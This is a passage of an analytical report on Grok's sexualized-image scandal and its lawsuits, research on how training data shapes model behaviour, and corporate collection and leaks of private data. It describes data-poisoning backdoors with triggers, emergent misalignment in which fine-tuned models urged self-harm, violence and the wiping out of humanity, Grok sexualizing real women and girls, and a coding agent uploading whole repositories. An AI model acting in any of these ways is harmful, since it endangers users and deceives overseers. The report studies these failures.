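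Bouchaud describes teenagers, most of them girls, who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as making them appear as a ballerina. In the replies, other users then asked Grok to sexualize the girls, and it did. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who told Grok on January 5 to delete a sexualized picture of her because she had not given permission.

The counts also miss everything that Grok made in private. All three studies used images that Grok's account had posted on X, but its separate app and website let people generate images that nobody else could see. *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection group, describes topless images of girls found on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. The foundation's only evidence that Grok was the tool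 was the users' claims. Still, these images were more extreme than most of what researchers found on X, so the public counts probably understate the worst material as well as the total.

The counts also don't measure how long each image stayed up or how many people saw it. Of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on January 15, a day after X announced its wider restrictions. Engadget reported that images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts.

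Grok probably added considerable risk even though "nudifying" apps had existed for years. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to the *Times*. Grok produced at least 40 times as many sexualized images of women in nine days. The comparison is rough, because a video takes more work than an edited photograph and nobody knows how many images the private apps produce. But Grok was free at first, needed no technical skill and posted the result under the victim's own photograph, where friends and colleagues could see it. This added harm even if someone could have made the same picture elsewhere.

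### Whether the restrictions worked

AI Forensics returned to X on January 13 and 14 and found that fewer than 10% of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The drop is far too large to be sampling error. Other things changed at the same time, so better filters may not be the cause.

The most important change was in who could use the tool. Verified accounts made 22% of the images before the limit to paying users and virtually all of them afterward. If only 10% of paying users' images had shown minimal attire all along, everyone else's share would have needed to be about 65% to produce the original average of 53%. Removing the nonpaying users would then have lowered the overall share to 10% without any change to Grok's filters. There is no particular reason to think that paying users were so much more restrained, but AI Forensics' two averages cannot rule it out.

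The new measurement also can't separate the effects of the two restrictions, because it came several days after the limit to paying users and overlapped with the announcement of the wider block. Some users may have lost interest, feared punishment after Musk's warning or moved to the app. X may also have tightened its filters before it announced anything.

Grok's responses to particular requests are better evidence. After the wider restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still dress them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A change in who was using Grok would not explain this difference. The new guardrail evidently blocked some requests, but users could get around it by choosing different clothes.

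The restrictions also had gaps. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images and digitally undress people after X had supposedly limited the feature. According to The Jerusalem Post, xAI said that it blocked sexualized images of real people in places where they are illegal, so the protection depended partly on the user's location. The Grok app and website remained less restricted than X. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On January 20, AI Forensics could still generate sexualized images of people. The conversations may not be typical of private use, but they show that xAI had not applied X's restrictions to the whole product.

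Restricting the tool to paying users probably reduced the total harm, because the number of images fell sharply. But subscribers could still make such images, and AI Forensics accused X of having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". A fee deters casual users and leaves a payment record that could help police identify offenders, but it doesn't lessen the harm to a woman whom a subscriber undresses in an image.

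### The legal and financial aftermath

SpaceX took on these problems when it bought xAI in February. In its investor prospectus, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX acknowledges that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes bring "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also lists investigations in several countries, proposed class actions and the past loss of access to certain markets. Ireland's data protection regulator also opened an inquiry in February into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's. The prospectus is not an admission of wrongdoing, because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, but SpaceX can no longer argue that the danger of such modes is unforeseeable.

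SpaceX had set aside about $530 million for litigation as of December 2025. Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, explain that complaints about sexualized images account for only part of this. By August 2026 the reserve was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX also faces disputes over privacy and patents, so neither figure is an estimate of the cost of Grok's images, and the decrease does not show that claims about the images have become less serious.

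Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and other Musk companies on November 23, 2026 under their consumer protection laws. According to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press report, Virginia claims that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. It also alleges that Grok's published system prompt instructed the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. If so, some of the problems were foreseeable from the prompt. These remain allegations, and both states draw heavily on news reports, so their complaints add little independent evidence to the press coverage.

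In reply, SpaceX's AI unit called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that such content and nonconsensual explicit images of real people have no place on X or Grok. It blamed "bad actors" for finding ways to misuse the tool and said it had promptly tightened protections. It also said it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies the police.

The users who asked for these pictures bear responsibility for them, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, which is evidence against the claim that users had to find ways to misuse Grok. Whether the company acted promptly depends on the date from which its response is measured. X limited the feature to paying users 11 days after Grok's apology for the picture of two girls, and it announced the wider restrictions six days after that. CCDH estimates that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images by then.

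Virginia also alleges that X misled the public in January about how much it had fixed. AI Forensics and the *Times* both support the factual part of this claim, since the app and website could still make sexualized images. However, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X had promised to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures in this way. Read literally, that promise covers only Grok's account on X. The dispute may depend on whether an ordinary person would have understood it to include the app.

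New Mexico filed a similar suit on December 1. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state alleges Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, some of them children, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. The state's announcement does not give dates for those warnings. If they came before the launch, they would seriously weaken the company's claim that it responded promptly. New Mexico also objects that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent.

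New Mexico wants $5,000 for each willful violation. If a court counted 60 images as 60 violations, the penalty would be $300,000, which is trivial for SpaceX. The state also wants the defendants to give up their profits, which could cost them far more. A court order to change the product would do more to prevent a repeat.

European lawmakers banned nudification tools outright. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added it to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July, six months after AI Forensics had warned of a gap in European law. The EU's Digital Services Act required X to assess and reduce the risks of its platform but did not cover Grok's own app and website, and the AI Act did not regulate what a general-purpose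 model produced. Because the new ban applies to AI systems rather than social networks, a company should find it harder to escape the rules by moving a feature from one to the other.

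## How harmful or unvetted training data changes a model's behavior

Musk blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 partly on "garbage" in the model's training. Researchers can test such claims by training models that differ only in their training data. The results depend on what the model learns from the data, because it is much harder to remove facts from a trained model than to change how it responds.

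### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same kind of text with certain biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers measured weapons knowledge indirectly, through questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves but indicate how much a model knows about the field.

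To build the filter, the researchers had another AI model list terms typical of the unwanted subject. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's companion article on the project, gives the length of the list as about 6,000 terms. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and cleared almost half of them, so much of what the strict filter removed was probably harmless. Filtering more than 400 million documents in this way increased the total computation by less than 1%.

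The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they judged each answer separately. They did slightly better when they saw all the answers together, perhaps because the answer choices contained hints. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the biology test, so the researchers removed the questions whose answers other models could guess.

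O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's processing of a chosen subject. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. But 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker. The researchers expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

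Filtering the training data failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

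This weakness adds little risk if the user could have found and read the same paper. It matters more when a company connects a model to confidential files, because the model can then look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also use the same property to control access, by training a model without the dangerous material and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of that material.

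Anthropic got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. Its score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

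of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of harmless science, code, prose or general knowledge. But the unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that the result is weak evidence about filtering a model with expert knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in testing can fail in use. Their most accurate classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 on AI-written test documents. But when they used it to double-check the flagged documents in the real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained with no filtering. The real documents probably differed too much from the AI-written ones.

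*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and passages. At the largest size, the model trained without the medical words and passages predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The model trained without whole documents did as well as an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

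These were still small models, and medicine is an unusually broad subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Broad filters also remove useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical exams, so they would be useless to a doctor. Filtering is meant to make this knowledge hard to restore, whereas a better prompt or more training can fix over-refusal.

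Developers of biological models already accept that tradeoff. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of the genetic model Evo 2 excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *DETER* (2026) describes an attempt to go further by using the dangerous text during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later.

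### When narrow training changes general behavior

Fine-tuning data can also change how a model behaves on subjects the data never mentions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

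*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching examples also contained security flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. It seems to have depended on the apparent intent behind giving bad code to an unsuspecting user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The incorrect advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, while correct advice in the same fields caused none. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. The effect was about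 as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of refusal training doesn't fully explain it.

Wang and colleagues think the model adopts a persona. During pretraining, it learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen its tendency to imitate villains, who are more likely to give such answers, and the model would pick up their other habits too. To test this, the researchers separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million patterns. One was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

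Two studies support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the patterns' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the persona before any harmful fine-tuning, which is better evidence of a cause than finding it in a model that already misbehaves. But other researchers attribute the effect to the training process itself, and Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them fairly.

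The effect also varies far more than the first reports suggested. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with open weights on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. If a model showed a behavior at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterward, its score for that behavior was

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5 because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes need caution because Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have changed too little of Qwen's unusual design.

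Training on insecure code gave these models a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, although it made them more discriminatory. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialized for programming. The most famous example of emergent misalignment, training on insecure code, is therefore a poor guide to how other models will behave.

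Harmless data can produce similar results. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a model on unusual aesthetic preferences and generated 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent. Of the coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with the 4.0% another team reported after training on malicious code. Because almost a quarter of the answers were incoherent, some of the misalignment seen at these low rates may reflect damage to the model rather than a villainous persona.

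Researchers also disagree about how easy the problem is to fix. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with fewer than 200 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally quick recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A company that sees a quick recovery should therefore check that it lasts.

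Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. Ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. If SpaceX trains Grok on its employees' work as planned, mistakes in that work are therefore unlikely to make Grok broadly misaligned, and Grok is more likely to learn the mistakes.

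### Planted documents in data nobody has read

It takes much less bad data to change a model's behavior if somebody designs the data to do harm. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model to misbehave, often only when it encounters a particular phrase, called a trigger. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary safety tests can miss the problem.

Experts had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 72 models, trained for the study, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers planted documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. In these tests, 250 documents were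 enough at every model size, but 100 were not.

Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the effect had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's exposure. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the lower percentage.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

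Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether behavior planted in pretraining would survive later safety training, though in a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behavior. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more harmful planted behavior survived later training on clean data. This behavior was stronger in larger models and sometimes appeared even when poisoned text made up only 0.0005% of the pretraining data.

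Spot checks would probably miss a few hundred planted documents in a bulk purchase. Suppose someone had planted 250 messages among 100 million emails, the number in the Spirit Airlines records that Google offered to buy. A reviewer who read 10,000 emails at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the planted ones. An automated search would do better if the reviewer knew what to look for.

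The attacker still has to get the documents into the data. Private data may be safer than public data here, because anyone can publish a web page but far fewer people can add to a company's internal files. Customers and strangers can still send emails and support requests, though, and an employee can add almost anything. An outsider who wanted to poison a bankrupt company's records would usually have had to send the company messages before knowing that an AI developer would buy the records. The experiments measure what planted text can do but don't measure how often anyone plants it.

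### Why some toxic text can help

Removing all bad text from training data can make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

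| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes, in this case to make the output less toxic. Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction worked better on that model than on the model trained without it. Li and colleagues think that a model with few toxic examples mixes up toxicity with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly and a correction can target it.

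The strong-steering result is less impressive because strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little such damage and still cut toxicity by two-thirds, so it is the better evidence. The benefit from steering peaked at 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that. Li and colleagues trained only two models at each level, all of them tiny by current standards, so the best percentage for a commercial model could be very different.

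They also tested whether the 4chan text made the model harder to jailbreak. With strong steering, attacks on the model trained with 4chan text succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts, compared with 46% for the clean model. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be chance. Without steering, attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with the case for filtering. Specialized knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can filter it out. A tendency such as rudeness comes from too much text for filtering to eliminate it. A model may also have to recognize an insult to avoid one, whereas it can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen without knowing how. Rathi and Radford's experiment supports this last point, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the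 unfiltered model did.

### Which looser choices raise the risk

Removing the filter that keeps specialized weapons knowledge out of training data is the clearest way to make a model more dangerous, because later training tends to hide such knowledge rather than remove it. The risk should be greater if the material is secret, because people without access to it could not get the same help elsewhere. This claim about secret material is an inference from how models learn, since the experiments used public text.

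For fine-tuning data, the number of documents matters less than who wrote them and how many are wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers focus their checks on data used near the end of training. A company could reasonably accept many mediocre staff documents for pretraining but still review a much smaller set of medical answers for fine-tuning. It should also record where bulk data came from and who could add to it, because these records may reveal an opportunity for poisoning that a spot check would miss.

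Allowing more offensive text into pretraining need not be reckless if the developer corrects the model afterward. But a company that allows more of this text and cuts back on safety training would get the more toxic model in the first row of the table without the benefits in the rows below. Even if Grok's training data did contain a lot of hateful text, Musk's explanation for its posts is incomplete, because xAI also chose the later training and instructions that should have limited that text's effect.

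## How companies obtain non-public data, and leaks before training

Developers are turning to non-public data because they have used up most of the good public text and because public text shows little of how people do their jobs. A sales report on a website doesn't show which spreadsheets its writer opened, which figures she corrected or whom she asked for help. A chatbot can work without that information, but companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer and must choose each next step.

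In 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended recording his employees' computer use by telling them that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. He added that Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce the same data.

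People usually produce such records for purposes other than training AI. Some know that a developer will train on their words and can refuse, while others don't know and have no way to refuse.

### Chats with a chatbot

Consumer chats are the easiest private data for a developer to get, because users type them straight into its product. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. These findings are tentative because the policies were often vague and the researchers could not see what the companies did in practice.

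Anthropic had only just joined this group. Until August 2025, it generally did not train on consumer chats unless a user sent feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. It then asked users of its free and individual paid plans to choose whether to allow training, with the setting on by default. Anthropic extended the storage period from 30 days to five years for users who left it on. Business customers kept their existing terms.

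A user who accepts such terms can agree only for herself. If she asks a chatbot how to help a friend with an eating disorder, information about the friend's illness goes into the same record, and the friend has no setting to control how it is used.

xAI has disclosed very little about its use of chats. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* checks whether the company has published 20 kinds of information about its training data, including which of its products supply data and how it tells their users. xAI scored zero on all 20. On those two questions, the Stanford researchers quote a privacy policy that lets xAI use people's prompts, files, images and voice recordings "to develop and improve our Service". They decided that this did not directly answer either question.

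A zero on this test means that xAI didn't explain its practices, not that it misused anyone's chats. The report draws on documents about Grok 3, a 2025 model, so it does not describe what SpaceX has done since it bought xAI. But the quoted policy allows xAI to share users' content with "related companies", which presumably now include SpaceX, and to disclose it in connection with "business transfers". Transfer clauses like this one help explain how a failed company's customer records can come up for sale.

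### Contractors' old files and dead companies' records

Some developers have asked individual workers for records of real work. *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs*, a January 2026 WIRED article, describes a project by OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that supplies people to produce AI data. The companies reportedly asked contractors for actual documents, spreadsheets or slides they had made in past or current jobs. The stated purpose was to compare AI agents with human professionals, so the files were meant for testing models and not necessarily for training them.

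The instructions told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first, so each contractor had to decide what a former employer would consider confidential. A consultant may delete a client's name from a slide but leave in sales figures that identify the client to anyone in the industry. The contractor agrees to the upload and gets paid for it, but the former employer and its clients may never find out.

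Buying a failed company's archive yields far more data at once. Google's offer for the Spirit Airlines records came to less than two cents per message. Constantin reports that another bidder later offered more.

SpaceX's informal talks about buying startups' records suggest a wider plan, because they concern a continuing source of data rather than a single auction. Until now the company has trained Grok on posts from X and on the work of in-house specialists called AI tutors, a team for which it paused hiring in June 2026. Unlike the tutors, who know their work is for training Grok, someone who complained about a manager in a startup's chat channel three years ago had no reason to expect an AI company to read it. The talks may not lead to a purchase. SpaceX did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment, so it is unclear whether it would remove names before training.

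### SpaceX's staff and Cursor's customers

SpaceX also has its own archive of staff communications and other work, which Musk plans to use to train Grok. "In a way, it will be trained on you", he told employees in August 2026, and asked them to think of themselves as the model's parents. According to Free Press Journal, he expected the model to inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, and presented this as a way to give future AI human values.

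The fine-tuning experiments make part of this argument plausible, because they showed that harmful examples can spread bad behavior. But they did not show that staff emails would give a model good values. Office records are also an unlikely source of values. An engineer's emails are much more about valves and deadlines than about how to treat people, and some will be about quarrels or dismissals.

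If SpaceX mainly wanted to teach values to Grok, it could ask willing employees to write and rate examples, which would take much less private data. The archive would be more useful for teaching Grok engineering and office work.

SpaceX has not specified which messages, software logs or performance measures it will use, or what privacy rules will apply. Employees heard about the plan from Musk himself, but that does not mean they agreed to it, and workers who depend on the company for a salary may find it hard to object.

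A company may also gain access to customer data by acquiring the company that holds it. The Information reported that engineers at Cursor "discovered a potential problem" in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced its personal agent, Grok Bot, in August. Cursor was developing the agent. The investigation by Cursor's staff suggests that they could not rule out, without checking, that confidential data had reached SpaceX or that Grok had trained on it, but it does not establish that either happened.

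### Four points of failure

Private data can cause harm during collection, storage, training and output. A company may collect records that people did not agree to give it, or store records where the wrong person can open them. A developer may train a model on data that it had promised to leave out, and the finished model may reveal private data from its training.

A safeguard at one stage of handling data may do nothing at another. A company can keep its promise never to train on a customer's code and still have that code stolen from its servers. Deleting every stored copy of the data after training does not change the trained model. Evidence is limited in the same way, so proof that a file left somebody's laptop does not establish that it was used to train a model.

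Guardrails can make the storage problem worse, because developers need user data to monitor for misuse. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping user data for 30 days to "support our safety work", although several business customers had zero-data-retention agreements. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) lists this among the year's disputes over customer data. Critics who want developers to monitor users more closely but store less data about them may be making conflicting demands.

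### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026 Meta began recording what its US employees did on their work laptops. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and captured what was on the screen. Meta wanted its models to learn "how people actually complete everyday tasks" (quoted in Futurism). Most employees had to take part, according to TechSpot.

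*Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's employee-tracking software could draw on more than 200 apps and websites. It could therefore capture messages from people outside the program, such as a colleague in Europe writing to someone in California, as well as matters unrelated to work. One employee wrote that they had opened tax and medical information on a work computer, "as have many thousands of employees". Screen-recording software captures whatever an employee opens, though no one has confirmed that Meta's recordings included those documents.

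In May more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program. They warned that collecting the data created a risk of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". Meta responded in June with more exemptions and a button that stopped the recording for 30 minutes at a time. The button could help employees who remembered to press it before doing something private, such as making a doctor's appointment, but it was less useful when a private message appeared unexpectedly.

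The petitioners were soon proved right. Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president who oversees AI research, said the company found a security problem on June 18 and dealt with it within four hours, but the first fix did not hold. On June 22, staff learned from an internal notice that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to other employees. WIRED saw documents listing "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data" among the contents. Meta paused the program the same day.

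The number of tables is a poor guide to how many people the exposure affected, since one table can hold a single record or millions. The categories of data are more informative, and include the content of conversations and judgments about employees' performance, which are far more sensitive than a log of mouse clicks.

While still investigating, Meta said it had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Outsiders cannot check this without records of who opened the tables. The public evidence shows that thousands of people could have read the data, but not that anyone did. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) describes the cause as a mistake in access permissions, with no outside attacker.

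The exposure could harm employees even if the data stayed inside the company. An employee may care more about hiding a poor performance rating from a coworker than from a criminal abroad. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Kasriel said that Meta would restart the program only once it was confident in its data protection.

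This was a storage failure, and it would have been just as serious if Meta had never trained a model on the recordings. But the plan to train on them contributed to it, because Meta had gathered the recordings for that purpose. Without the program, many of these details would have stayed scattered across separate apps or gone unrecorded.

### Grok Build's uploads in July 2026

Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceX's AI unit, runs on a programmer's own computer. To fix a bug, it has to send some of the relevant code to a model on the company's servers. In July 2026, a researcher who uses the name cereblab found that version 0.2.93 was also uploading entire repositories to storage that the AI unit controlled.

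A repository contains a project's files and the history of their changes, so uploading it can expose even a password that a programmer deleted last year. The Hacker News (2026) describes how cereblab intercepted an upload, rebuilt the repository from it and recovered a file that the agent had been told not to open. The instruction did not keep the file out of the upload because the upload did not depend on what the model read.

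In another test, the researcher used a 12-gigabyte repository of files that the model never opened. The exchange with the model was about 192 kilobytes, while the separate upload was 5.1 gigabytes, roughly 27,800 times as much. The researcher chose the size of the repository, and a small project would have made the ratio far lower. The more important finding is that the upload contained files the task did not require.

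*Every agent will have a grok build moment*, by the security company Cantina, confirms this with a stricter test. Cantina turned off all of the agent's tools, so it could not read files or run commands. The repository still left the machine, because a background program was packaging every file in the project tracked by Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, plus the reachable history.

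The consequences depended on where people ran the tool. One user who started it in their home directory, the folder that holds most of a person's files, reported that it uploaded their documents, photos, videos, password database and SSH keys (files that let a programmer log in to other computers). Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes this account and adds that he had seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded so much.

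Turning off the setting that let the company use data to improve its models reportedly did not stop the uploads. Cantina disagrees, because SpaceX's AI unit told it that the collection excluded users who had opted out or had zero-data-retention plans, and this was consistent with Cantina's own observations. The two accounts may concern different settings or versions. A setting can also control training without controlling collection. A person who turns off "improve the model" probably expects her files to stay on her computer, but with that wording the company promises only not to use them to improve the model.

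On July 12, soon after the problem became public, the company made a change on its own servers that turned off the collection, so users did not have to install an update. On July 13 Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Two days later the company published Grok Build's code, including the part that had collected the repositories, and began paying outsiders to find security flaws.

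Programmers can use the published code to check what the tool sends from now on, but not what happened to files it had already uploaded. About two hours after the company announced the deletion, Cantina found that the storage system still recognized the names of some uploaded files, though Cantina could not retrieve any of the uploaded code. The deletion may still have been under way, and Cantina does not claim that it failed, but customers have no independent way to confirm that it succeeded.

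Deletion also can't undo an exposure. If a repository contained a database password, anyone who copied the password before the deletion could still use it until the owner changed it. Axios advises affected developers that they may need to change their passwords. It also reports that it remained unclear how many users were affected, how long the files were stored and whether anyone looked at them.

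Cantina found no evidence that the company trained models on the repositories. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because Cantina studied the program on users' machines and could not see what happened on the company's servers. On the public evidence, Grok Build collected much more than its users had reason to expect, and nobody outside the company knows whether anything went wrong with the data after that.

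### The open Grok apps of November 2026

Four months later, reporters described another Grok Build leak, this time from a different product with almost the same name. Appwrite's *Grok Build Mode* distinguishes the coding agent from a feature in the Grok chat app that builds and publishes a website or small program from a description. SpaceX's AI unit introduced the feature in July for its most expensive plan. It opened the feature to everyone in August, as xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) announced.

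Claroc, a security company, collected the addresses of Grok-built apps and tried to open them without signing in. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the counts.

| Apps | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses found | 43,601 |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 |
| Apps still online | 37,571 |
| Open without signing in | 35,578 |
| Open, with internal or sensitive information | About 3,600 (one in ten) |
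| Open, with private data | About 650 to 800 |

The widely reported figure that 95% of apps were open is accurate but exaggerates the problem, since most of them were games, calculators and advertising pages that their creators had good reason to make public. Claroc estimated from a sample, using automated screening and manual review, that about 2% of the open apps had private data. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) describes a leak affecting thousands of users, which fits Claroc's estimate only if it includes the wider category of internal information.

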